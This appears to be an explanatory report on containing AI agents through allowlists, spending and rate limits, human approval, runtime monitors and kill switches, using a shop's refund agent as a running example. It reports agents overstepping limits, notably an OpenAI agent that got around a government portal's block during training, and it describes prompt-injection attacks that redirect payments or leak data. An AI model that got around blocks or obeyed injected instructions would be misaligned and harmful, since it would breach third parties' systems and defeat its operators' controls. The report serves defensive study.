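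The portal blocked the agent's request, and the agent got around the block. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent also used three other government websites, where Australian officials say it saw only public information.

An offensive task can't explain this case, because the agent had only been asked to find things out. The case also shows a limit to what an operator can achieve by controlling its own site, since the barrier that failed was on the Australian government's side, and OpenAI's ownership of the machines its model ran on did nothing to strengthen it. But this was a training exercise, and it isn't clear which of OpenAI's commercial safeguards were running, so a shop can't use it to estimate how often a purchased agent would do the same.

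The Australian government did not notice the breach itself either. OpenAI knew about it in August and notified the government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Emails and texts show further delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

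AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few of the victims noticed anything. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected its models either. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing records of what its agents had done, and most businesses that use agents have neither the staff nor the habit to do this. If the shop's agent got into somebody else's system while looking for a customer's photo, the shop would probably find out only if the system's owner complained.

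## Allowlists and what they guarantee for any model

A shop that probably wouldn't notice a break-in by its agent needs a control that blocks the attempt. An allowlist does this even if nobody predicted the break-in, because the enforcement point blocks everything that isn't on the list. If the refund agent's allowlist includes no tool for opening web addresses, the agent can't follow a customer's link to a photo or attack the site that hosts it.

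### How the check works

Suppose someone emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the refund to go to a new card. The model returns a tool call with the payment tool's name, an amount and the new card number. The harness passes the call to the enforcement point, which looks for the tool's name on the allowlist. If the name is there, the enforcement point compares each argument with the rule for that tool, for example that the order number must exist in the shop's database. It then checks the destination (the card, email address or network address that would receive the money or data) and which agent made the call. If everything matches, the tool runs. If anything doesn't match or no rule covers the call, the enforcement point refuses it, and the harness returns the refusal to the model as text.

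The identity check matters because an agent that uses an employee's login also gets the employee's access rights. Turner reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity. It also suggests that a proxy add the credential to each request, so that a hijacked agent has no credential to leak.

A blocklist forbids specific actions and allows everything else, so its author has to think of every harmful action in advance. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never pay a new card", is weaker still, because a hidden instruction in the customer's email can override it. The NCSC also warns that on long tasks an instruction can disappear when the harness compresses earlier text. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that had to manage their own privileges. Crafted hidden instructions succeeded in 79% of cases on average when the agents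 planned their work first, and in 91% when they didn't.

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared these approaches on one small agent built on a DeepSeek model. The tests covered 30 scenarios with planted instructions for a harmful transfer, email or deletion, and 20 ordinary tasks. An attack counted only if it changed something, such as an entry in a ledger. Without any defence, a third of the attacks worked. Yin then let the attacker rewrite failed attacks for seven rounds.

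| Defence | Attacks that worked at first | After seven rounds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocklist of keywords | 20% | 83% | 100% |
| List of allowed values for each argument | 7% | 30% | 100% |
| Recorded confirmation before any risky tool runs | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the prompt instructions, the agent resisted every attack but also failed all 20 ordinary tasks. The blocklist got worse each round because the attacker kept finding words that weren't on it. The list of allowed values also let some attacks through, because they used values that were on it. With the confirmation check, the model requested the harmful action in 83% of cases by the last round, and the software blocked it every time. Yin worked alone, wrote all four defences and used a small test, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between the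 blocklist and the confirmation check.

### The refund agent's list

Here is a careless first list for the refund agent, in pseudocode, which is plain language laid out like a program.

```
ALLOW look_up_order(any order)
ALLOW send_email(any recipient, any text)
ALLOW send_payment(any recipient, any amount)
REFUSE everything else
```

This allowlist stops the agent from deleting files or changing prices, but it checks only tool names. A hijacked model can still send the account's whole $5,000 to a stranger, or look up orders one after another and email them out. A tighter list ties every action to the customer who wrote in.

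```
customer = the address that sent the email being handled

ALLOW look_up_order(order)
      IF order belongs to customer
ALLOW refund(order)
      IF order exists in the shop's database
      AND order belongs to customer
      AND order has not been refunded before
      (the money returns to the card that paid)
ALLOW reply(text)
      TO customer only
REFUSE everything else
```

The enforcement point reads the customer's address from the mailbox and the card from the order record, so the model supplies neither. The refund tool has no recipient field, so a hijacked model cannot enter a stranger's card number. This is safer than letting the model supply a recipient and then checking it.

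| What the hidden instruction asks for | Loose list | Tight list |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $5,000 to a stranger's card | Goes through | Impossible, as the tool takes no card number |
| Email other customers' orders to the attacker | Goes through | Refused |
| Refund the attacker's own kettle, which works perfectly | Goes through | Goes through |
| Make a false promise in the reply | Goes through | Goes through, but only to the address that wrote |

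Email senders are easy to forge, so an attacker could still write in another customer's name and get the agent to refund her. The money would go to her card, so the forger would gain nothing, but the shop would lose the price of a kettle. The allowlist doesn't check whether a complaint is true, and limiting how many of these refunds go out in a day requires an action bound.

### Enforcement outside the model

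Several groups have built enforcement points of this kind. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes one for agents that act on a developer's computer. It checks each tool call against written rules and allows it, denies it or asks the user. It works with Claude Desktop, among other applications, so the model can run in a data centre while the check runs on the developer's computer.

Aravind sent AgentWall 14 test calls, and it handled 13 as intended. In the other, it refused a request to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule against deleting the whole disk also matched the folder's path. No model was involved in the test, so the results would be the same for any model. For the same reason, they don't show how many attacks would get past AgentWall in use, or how much work an agent would still finish.

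Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that other programs can embed, with the same three outcomes. They say they measured neither its accuracy nor its effect on useful work, so readers can judge only the design. They write that unknown tools and ambiguous cases "fail closed", meaning the software refuses them. In the procedure they print, however, a tool that the software recognises goes ahead if no rule matches it and nobody has marked it as needing confirmation. If the shop installed a tool for exporting customer records and forgot to write a rule for it or mark it for confirmation, the agent could use it, whereas a strict allowlist would block it.

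The other detail is in an example much like the refund agent, where an agent answers support tickets. Under the example policy, a reply goes out automatically if the tool call states a confidence of at least 0.9. But the model fills in the tool call, so a hijacked model can write 0.95. An enforcement point has to rely on facts the model can't write.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) follows this principle. A language model drafts fixed rules from a company's written policy, and ordinary code checks the drafts. After that, no model takes part in any decision. The rules use only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, never the agent's claims. The researchers tested the rules on a simulated retail help desk, with an agent built on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 model. Without the rules, 30.8% of the agent's changes to customers' records broke the policy, although nobody was attacking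 it. With the rules, 6.9% did. The researchers decided which clauses counted, and on a looser reading of one clause the improvement was 2.6-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

They also ran the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The most important rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the rules and in none of the 288 runs with them. For seven of the nine attack goals, the rules only had to check whether the user had named the recipient, so they didn't have to recognise the wording of any attack. In eight runs, though, the agent redirected the injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allowed.

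For comparison, they ran Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes new rules for each request. It cut the attack success rate to 5.6%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded exploited requests that name no recipient, such as paying a bill "like last month", so the rules couldn't specify one. This approach would be worse for the shop, because its requests come from strangers, and an attacker who emailed as a customer would be helping to write the rules.

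### CaMeL and its separation of plan and data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further than an allowlist and changes how the agent reads. It uses two models. The first receives only the trusted request and writes a plan, while the second processes outside text and has no tools (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks rules before each tool call.

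In the shop, the trusted request would be a standing instruction to handle refund emails. The first model would write a short program that gets the order number from the email, looks up the order, checks whether the complaint justifies a refund, and pays if it does. The second model would read the email to supply the order number and judge the complaint. Outside text can't add steps to the program, so a hidden instruction to email the customer list would fail. But outside text can still influence which steps the program takes, for example by making the second model answer that the complaint is justified.

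### The same limits with a different model

If limits on actions protect the shop no matter who made the model, they should keep working when the model changes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested this with five models from three makers. They split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL around each agent.

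| Model | Maker | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated the large differences in how well the models resisted attacks. The smallest model probably resisted attacks partly because it was bad at finishing tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since other testers have broken every frontier model with attacks tailored to each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without rules about particular tools or arguments, so the results support separating plans from outside text more than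 allowlists.

Yu and colleagues' result is closer to a test of an allowlist. When they replaced Gemma with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and kept the same banking rules, attacks again never succeeded. However, payments were diverted to known recipients in 2.8% of runs with Gemma and 7.9% with Llama. Yin's combination of recorded confirmations and allowed values also stopped every attack on DeepSeek's model and a small Llama. *PACE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another system that checks actions outside the model. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often against this system than against CaMeL or Progent with all three models tested, although the system's designers ran the comparison.

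*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a contrary result. With enforcement on, attacks taken from AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku but 47.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4. On the researchers' own tasks, the rate for Grok 4 with enforcement was only 0.9%. The most likely explanation is that the rules suited those tasks but left gaps in AgentDojo's, and attacks got through those gaps far more often with Grok 4 than with the other two models.

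If so, the result doesn't contradict the others. The choice of model hardly matters for the actions that a complete list blocks. If the list has many gaps, the shop is relying on the model's maker again, and it may not realise this if it tested the list with a well-behaved model.

### How permitted actions still cause harm

The most dangerous tool to put on an allowlist is one that can do anything, such as a shell, the command line through which a user controls a computer. Suppose the shop adds a shell so that the agent can tidy a spreadsheet. If the payment key is on the same machine, the agent can now read it and call the payment service directly, bypassing every other rule. AgentWall tries to separate safe commands from dangerous ones and refuses, for example, any command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. But this set of forbidden patterns is a blocklist, and an agent could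 get around it by saving the script first and running it later. A tool that can only sort that spreadsheet is much safer.

A permitted destination can also pass data on. In the Superhuman case, that destination was a Google domain that hosted forms as well as images, and in OpenAI's tests it was the package service. The shop could make the same mistake by letting the agent write to the warehouse's shared mailbox, if that mailbox forwards messages to an outside contractor. Whoever writes the list has to know what each destination does with the data it receives.

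Steps that are each harmless can combine to cause harm. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user, so it messaged the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and it blocked every attack in their tests. The shop would face the same problem if one agent handled the mailbox and another handled refunds, because the refund agent would receive a stranger's words as a request from the mailbox agent.

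Some systems check permissions only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing and reviews the agent's broad access to finances, email and contracts only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every entry. The agencies recommend checking every request to prevent this.

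Lists also go out of date. The agencies warn that an old or incomplete list can give an agent more access than its owner intended. They recommend listing approved versions of tools as well as their names, because an update can change what a tool does. Web addresses can also change owners. If the shop lists a courier's tracking site and the courier goes out of business, somebody else can buy the domain and put hidden instructions on a page the agent is still allowed to visit.

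An allowlist can also be wrong from the start. In the airline part of Yu and colleagues' study, their software had to repair or reject 37% of the rules the language model drafted. One drafted rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have started work.

### Approval by a person

The enforcement point can hold a doubtful call until a person decides, instead of refusing it. Human approval can then catch what a rule misses. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from a British accountancy body, interprets AISI's incident report as placing human vigilance above technical barriers when agents are more capable. The strongest support for this view is the software maintainer who refused the agent's malicious code. But that maintainer wasn't one of AISI's controls, and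 AISI was lucky that the agent had picked a project whose maintainer was attentive.

In other cases, the approval step failed, as in half of the 20 product flaws on PromptArmor's list. A person can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the hacking test continue.

An attacker may also forge the approval. Yin cites an earlier defence that blocked every attack when its records of users' confirmations were genuine, but let 8.8% through when a tenth of the confirmations were forged. The shop should therefore accept an approval only when an employee presses a button on a screen that the agent can't operate, and should ignore any claim in an email that the manager has agreed.

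The other danger is asking for approval too often. Aravind argues that people get frustrated with a system that asks about every trivial step and eventually bypass it, and that they may approve unsafe actions under time pressure. He offers no measurements, but a simple calculation supports him. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes an hour and forty minutes, and nearly all of them will be fine. If the tight list handles the routine ones and leaves ten exceptions, checking takes five minutes, and the employee has a reason to look at each.

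If the model writes the approval request, a hidden instruction can also shape that text, and the employee may approve a refund for a "cracked kettle" without learning that the order was for a television. The enforcement point should instead build the request from the order record and show the customer's email beside it.

### What a list costs in useful work

Any rule that stops attacks can also stop legitimate work, sometimes a great deal of it. In *SPA* (2026), the strictest setting blocks any plan that feeds outside text into a sensitive tool. None of 949 attempted attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. This rule would make the refund agent useless, because the agent always gets the order number from a stranger's email.

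CaMeL reduces task completion less, but the size of the reduction depends on the model. According to Yu and colleagues, task completion in CaMeL's original headline test was 77% with it and 84% without it, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across the six model set-ups. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured it on industrial maintenance tasks, where completion fell by 21.6 points on average but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL's protection therefore carries over from one model to another much better than its usefulness does, so an organization with a weak model may get the same safety but far less work done.

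Supporters of narrow lists reply that most of this loss comes from trying to protect an agent that might do anything, and that when the task is known in advance, the agent loses only tools it doesn't need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) supports this with AgentDojo's published runs of GPT-4o. In one defence, a model read each task's description and picked the relevant tools before the agent started. Only 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 67.1% it managed undefended. A filter that tried to recognise malicious text let through 7.9% of attacks, but the agent completed only 42.1% of its tasks. The PACE system lost at most 2.9 points.

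Yu and colleagues found that their rules reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. They trace nearly all of the loss to tasks in which the agent must act on something it learns by reading. For example, the rules blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. The refund agent also learns the order number by reading, but the shop already has a record of every order and the card used to pay for it. The tight list can check the stranger's number against that record, so it should block few legitimate refunds.

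Before the shop switches the list on, it can check how many legitimate requests the list would refuse. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without them, and flagged any rule that kept refusing calls in runs that had gone well. One draft rule refused 95.9% of the calls in those runs. If the shop ran last year's complaints through the tight list, the list would probably refuse customers who wrote from a different address than the one they ordered with, people returning gifts that somebody else had bought, and buyers whose card had since expired. An employee could handle these cases. If the first group were large, the shop could add a rule that accepts a new address once the customer has entered a code sent to the old one.

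## Limits on the size, rate and total of actions

Suppose word spreads on an internet forum that the shop's agent will refund any kettle whose owner calls it cracked. Overnight, hundreds of people with undamaged kettles request refunds. Every request passes the tight allowlist, which doesn't limit the number of refunds per night.

An action bound adds such a rule. There are four kinds, and each leaves some harm possible.

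| What the bound limits | Example in the shop | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one action | No refund above 200 euros | Many smaller refunds |
| Rate | No more than 30 refunds an hour | A steady loss that continues all night |
| Running total | No more than 1,500 euros a day | The same loss again tomorrow |
| Physical range | A warehouse cart never exceeds walking pace | A slow cart blocks the fire exit |

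### Eight hours without supervision

Suppose the shop has a European branch that pays refunds in euros and uses the three refund limits in the table. On a normal day it refunds about 20 orders at an average of 38 euros, or about 760 euros. The staff leave at ten in the evening and return at six.

With only the 200-euro cap, the loss depends on how fast the software runs. Adding the hourly rate gives a definite worst case of 200 × 30 × 8 = 48,000 euros. The daily total cuts this to 1,500 euros. At full rate the agent pays out 6,000 euros an hour, so it reaches the total after 15 minutes, and the other seven and three-quarter hours add nothing. In general, the largest loss is the smaller of two numbers:

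size × rate × hours, and the running total

The effect of a limit depends on how the software counts. If a daily limit of 1,500 euros resets at midnight, the agent can pay out 3,000 euros in one night, half before midnight and half after. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours prevents this. Similarly, an agent could use an allowance of 30 refunds an hour in the first minute, unless the software also spaces them two minutes apart.

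A thief could take 1,500 euros every day, or 45,000 euros in a 30-day month. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, therefore keeps rolling weekly and monthly totals as well as a daily one. The branch normally refunds about 22,800 euros a month, so a monthly limit of 30,000 euros would leave room for ordinary business and cut the most a thief could take by a third.

Limits also block honest customers. If the branch sells a bad batch of kettles and 80 people report real cracks, the agent stops after 39 refunds and an employee has to handle the rest. An attacker who uses up the allowance in the first 15 minutes also leaves everyone else waiting until the next day. In experiments with *APEX* (2026), another payment system for agents, spending limits cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the system refused those over budget. A shop can't set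 its total below the amount needed for the busiest day it wants the agent to handle alone. A shop that refunds 200 orders a day needs a total of at least 7,600 euros, and its worst-case loss rises with that total.

### One total for ten agents

If the branch runs ten copies of its agent and each keeps its own daily total, they can pay out 15,000 euros between them, so one total has to cover all ten.

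A shared total can still fail if the agents check it at the same time. Suppose they have paid out 1,300 euros and all ten request a 200-euro refund at once. Each check shows room for another 200 euros, so all ten refunds go through and the total reaches 3,300 euros.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this kind of failure with a different budget, the fees companies pay to use a model. Several agents drawing on one budget without coordination overspent in all 30 runs, but none of 30 runs overspent when the software let only one agent at a time read and change the budget. Khan also collected 63 reports of agents overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 projects, including one user who lost about $2,150. Because he searched for such failures, the collection is little evidence of how common they are. For a single agent, a four-line counter kept to the limit as well as Khan's more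 elaborate software, so the shop doesn't need anything complicated.

The usual remedy is to reserve the money before paying it, as Agenra's checker does with its quotas. *Agent libOS* (2026) also counts each use against the allowance of the agent and of every process above it, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by starting more agents.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to payments. The software records the payee and the maximum amount in a ledger before it sends the payment provider a request, and it never deletes or lowers an entry. A retry reuses the original entry's number, so the provider can recognise it as a repeat if a confirmation gets lost. The guarantee also depends on the provider, which has to keep fees and retries within the stated maximum and reject any charge without an entry.

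The shop could instead divide the total among the agents. In *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating agents, an agent that hands work to another also hands over part of its budget and can't spend that part itself. But if ten agents split 1,500 euros equally, each would have 150 euros and couldn't pay a 200-euro refund. An early version of Concordat also let an agent raise its own budget by handing over a negative amount. The next version fixed this.

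### Changing the model, the site or the prompt

The calculation for the unsupervised night used the size of a refund, the rate, the number of hours and the total. None of these depends on the model or on where it runs.

| Set-up | Largest loss in eight hours |
|---|---|
| Hosted model, limits at the payment service | 1,500 euros |
| Weaker model from another maker, same limits | 1,500 euros |
| Model on the shop's own server, same limits | 1,500 euros |
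| Any model on any machine, limits only in the prompt | Whatever the account holds |

This assumes that the agent's login can't change the limits and that every refund goes through one payment service. Khan notes that a cap set by one model provider doesn't limit spending at others. Similarly, two payment services that each cap total refunds at 1,500 euros would together allow 3,000 euros.

The last row is different because the model decides whether to follow its prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated shop where the agent's standing instructions allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer demands a refund through PayPal and threatens to complain. Agents built on models as strong as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule. When software outside the model checked the refund's destination, the agent refused and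 passed the case to a person.

Newer tests show the same weakness. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who try to talk a retail agent into something its written policy forbids. The customers, who can't see the policy, invent emergencies, claim that an earlier agent approved the request, and change their approach when the agent resists. Across six models, two defences reduced the failure rate by only about 8 to 9% on average. Agents failed about 17% more often when the customer first completed an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation. The failure rates overstate how often agents took a forbidden action, because they also count agents that resisted the trick but then didn't give the customer the help that the policy allowed.

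Agents sometimes keep to a limit in their instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which a support agent, allowed to refund up to $500 itself, passed a customer's request for $899 to the billing department. But the same agent had been told to go through a script for keeping the customer, and it skipped the script because the wording looked like a prompt injection. It followed the spending limit because it judged that instruction to be legitimate, and a limit that depends on such a judgement doesn't guarantee a maximum refund.

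### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets had to limit fast automated actions long before language models existed. In November 2010 the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders over a set price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. They must also reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. These limits on size, rate and total must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", much as the shop's limits must be out of its agent's control.

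On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a morning because it had no working limit on the total. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight had installed new software on the system that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the day's orders activated it. The code split each customer's order into many small ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders.

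| | |
|---|---|
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Customer orders that set it off | 212 |
| Trades | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Unwanted positions | About $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold short |
| Loss | More than $460 million |

The trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each one would probably have let them through. Knight had a limit on the price of individual orders, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, including these 212.

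The most important missing limit was on Knight's total exposure. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders, and the firm had no overall capital limit that would automatically stop them. Senior staff saw the positions growing in a monitoring tool, but it lagged, sent no alerts and didn't show the limits. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected $2 million limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

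Knight's software contained no AI and ran on the company's own servers, but neither fact limited the loss. The legal requirement to have limits didn't either, though most of the rule had been binding for more than a year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule.

### Machines that need an override on board

A payment service can enforce refund limits from another continent because a refund can wait half a second. A robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time, so its limits have to be enforced on the robot itself. Location therefore matters for this kind of limit.

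Engineers call the usual method runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, drives the machine as long as it stays within a safe range. A monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to a much simpler, verified controller when the machine approaches the edge of that range. This is the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha and traces through flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical complement to testing when engineers can't verify the whole learned system.

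Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested it on two machines driven by neural networks. The simpler one is a pole that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into one number,

*s* = **x**ᵀ*P***x**

where **x** is the list of angles and speeds and *P* is a table of weights. The researchers chose *P* so that the simple controller can recover the pole from any state in which *s* is below 1. When *s* reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller, and it switches back to the neural network once *s* falls below 0.1. The gap stops the system from flipping back and forth between the two. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network made it less stable, and the simple controller recovered it.

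The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, and the motor needs a new command every 4. The slowest full cycle, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 milliseconds on one circuit board. A round trip to a distant data centre commonly takes tens of milliseconds, so a remote override would arrive too late.

The other machine was a rover that drove itself along a corridor using a laser scanner and a camera. As the rover neared an obstacle, the simple controller capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The caps limited the rover's speed where the walls were close, and it reached the end of the corridor.

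The board ran two separate systems. The first had internet access and ran the network, while the second had no internet access and ran the monitor and simple controller. An attacker who broke into the first could therefore change the network's requests but couldn't switch off the limits.

Nesti and colleagues point out that their simulated attack wasn't a proper cyberattack. The side limits were also weaker than the front ones. The researchers set them close to the rover to avoid false stops in a narrow corridor, partly because the network couldn't request more than 1 metre per second, a restriction the simulated attack removed. Both networks were small. The pole's network had 769 parameters, whereas a language model has billions.

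*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes tests of the same design on a modified F-16 fighter jet flown by a human pilot. The system enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and the area in which the aircraft could fly. It repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft could still return to level flight without breaking a limit. As the margin shrinks, it blends the pilot's commands with a recovery manoeuvre, which takes over completely when no margin is left. The aircraft stayed within all limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The system is also designed to supervise AI controllers, but these flights didn't test that.

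The jet's limit is more flexible than a cap on refunds, because the same dive can be allowed at high altitude and forbidden near the ground. But the jet's limit requires an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and nobody has a comparable model of how customers will react to an email.

Only the monitor, the simple controller and the sensors they rely on have to be on board. In the pole example, the monitor also switches to the simple controller when the network's output is late. If a model in a data centre steered a warehouse cart and the connection failed, a similar monitor could stop the cart, so the failure would cause a delay instead of a collision. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its simple controller must be able to keep it flying.

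The override should also differ in design from the system it supervises. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is that identical copies will share a fault, and the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the same neural network would therefore make a poor override.

### Harm that a number can't limit

Some harm takes only one action. If the agent can read the shop's payment key and write to strangers, a limit of one email a day would still let it leak the key, because the whole key, which is what a thief needs, fits in one short email. A cap works better on a customer list, since an agent that can look up only 50 orders a day can leak at most 50 customers' details a day.

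Deletion can be just as sudden. One command can erase the order database, so a limit of one command an hour doesn't help. Runtime assurance doesn't help either, because a deletion happens in one step and can't be corrected partway through, whereas the rover's monitor can correct its course ten times a second. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper about changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, contrasts controllers that act continuously with one-off changes. It proposes checking each change before it runs, but acknowledges that judging whether a change is safe remains probabilistic.

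Other kinds of harm have no useful unit of measurement. If the agent tells a customer that a kettle with a damaged cable is safe to use, the shop can count the reply, but the count doesn't measure the danger.

A limit set in money also usually measures only the operator's own loss. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading. Other investors bought and sold at those prices, and some did worse as a result.

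### Delays, reversible actions and staged release

When a numerical cap can't limit the harm, the shop can change the action so that a mistake does less damage, for example by delaying it. The shop could hold refunds until the evening, outgoing emails for an hour, and deletions for a week. A delay helps only if a person or an automated check reviews the action during the wait; otherwise, an email that leaks the payment key does the same damage an hour later.

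Making the action reversible is often better. Instead of a tool that erases orders, the shop can give the agent one that moves them to an archive from which only an employee can delete. A leaked secret can't be taken back, but the shop can limit the damage. The payment ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses single-use virtual cards, each with its own spending limit. If the agent leaks the number of a card that allows one payment of 38 euros, the thief gets 38 euros at most. The shop should also be able to cancel its main payment key quickly.

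Some actions can't be made reversible, such as telling a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe. For these, the shop can use a staged release, in which the agent first handles a few customers or only drafts replies, and gets more freedom as it builds a good record. But after 100 replies without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A staged release also does little against an attacker who waits until the agent has full access.

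Knight's experience shows that a staged release can miss an error and that reversing a release can make the problem worse. Knight had installed the new software a few servers at a time over several days, but nobody noticed that the technician had missed one. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which reactivated the old code on those servers too and increased the number of unintended orders.

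## Who can stop a running system, and how fast

Knight's staff tried to repair their software while it was still trading. Disconnecting it from the exchanges first would have stopped the orders, but the firm would still have held the shares it had bought by mistake. A kill switch for an AI agent likewise prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones.

Location matters more for stopping an agent than for limiting its actions, because people can only cut off what they control.

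### Five things to cut

No single button stops an AI system. A company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The shop's refund agent is far smaller, but even there an employee could shut off five different things, and shutting off any one of them leaves something running.

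| What someone cuts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process (the running harness) | New tool calls from that copy of the agent | Programs the agent has started, other copies, and a new copy if the server restarts it automatically |
| Access to the model | New decisions | Operations already in the harness's queue, and scripts the agent wrote earlier |
| Credentials | Anything that needs the cancelled key | Anything that uses another key |
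| Network | Everything that has to leave the machine | Changes to files on the machine itself |
| Power | Everything on that machine | Everything on other machines |

For the refund agent, the best first step is probably to cancel the payment key. If an employee cancels it at the payment service, every copy of the agent stops issuing refunds, whatever machine it runs on, while the shop's website and payroll keep working. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that organisations should prefer this kind of targeted shutdown, because shutting down everything to stop one agent can do more damage than the agent. Cancelling a key is itself a narrow kill switch, though the piece presents it as an alternative to one. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that works in a similar way. According to Axios,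 an operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

An operator can cancel only the credentials it knows about. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with login details that other people had exposed online, and OpenAI couldn't have cancelled those.

Credentials that expire on their own stop an agent even if nobody is watching. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them to keep agents from running indefinitely. Each morning, the shop could issue a payment key that expires at ten that evening. But if the harness can renew the key automatically, the expiry won't stop the agent.

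### Who can make each cut

| Deployment | Process | Access to the model | Credentials | Network | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | Shop | Shop or provider | Shop or payment service | Shop | Shop for its own server, provider for the model's |
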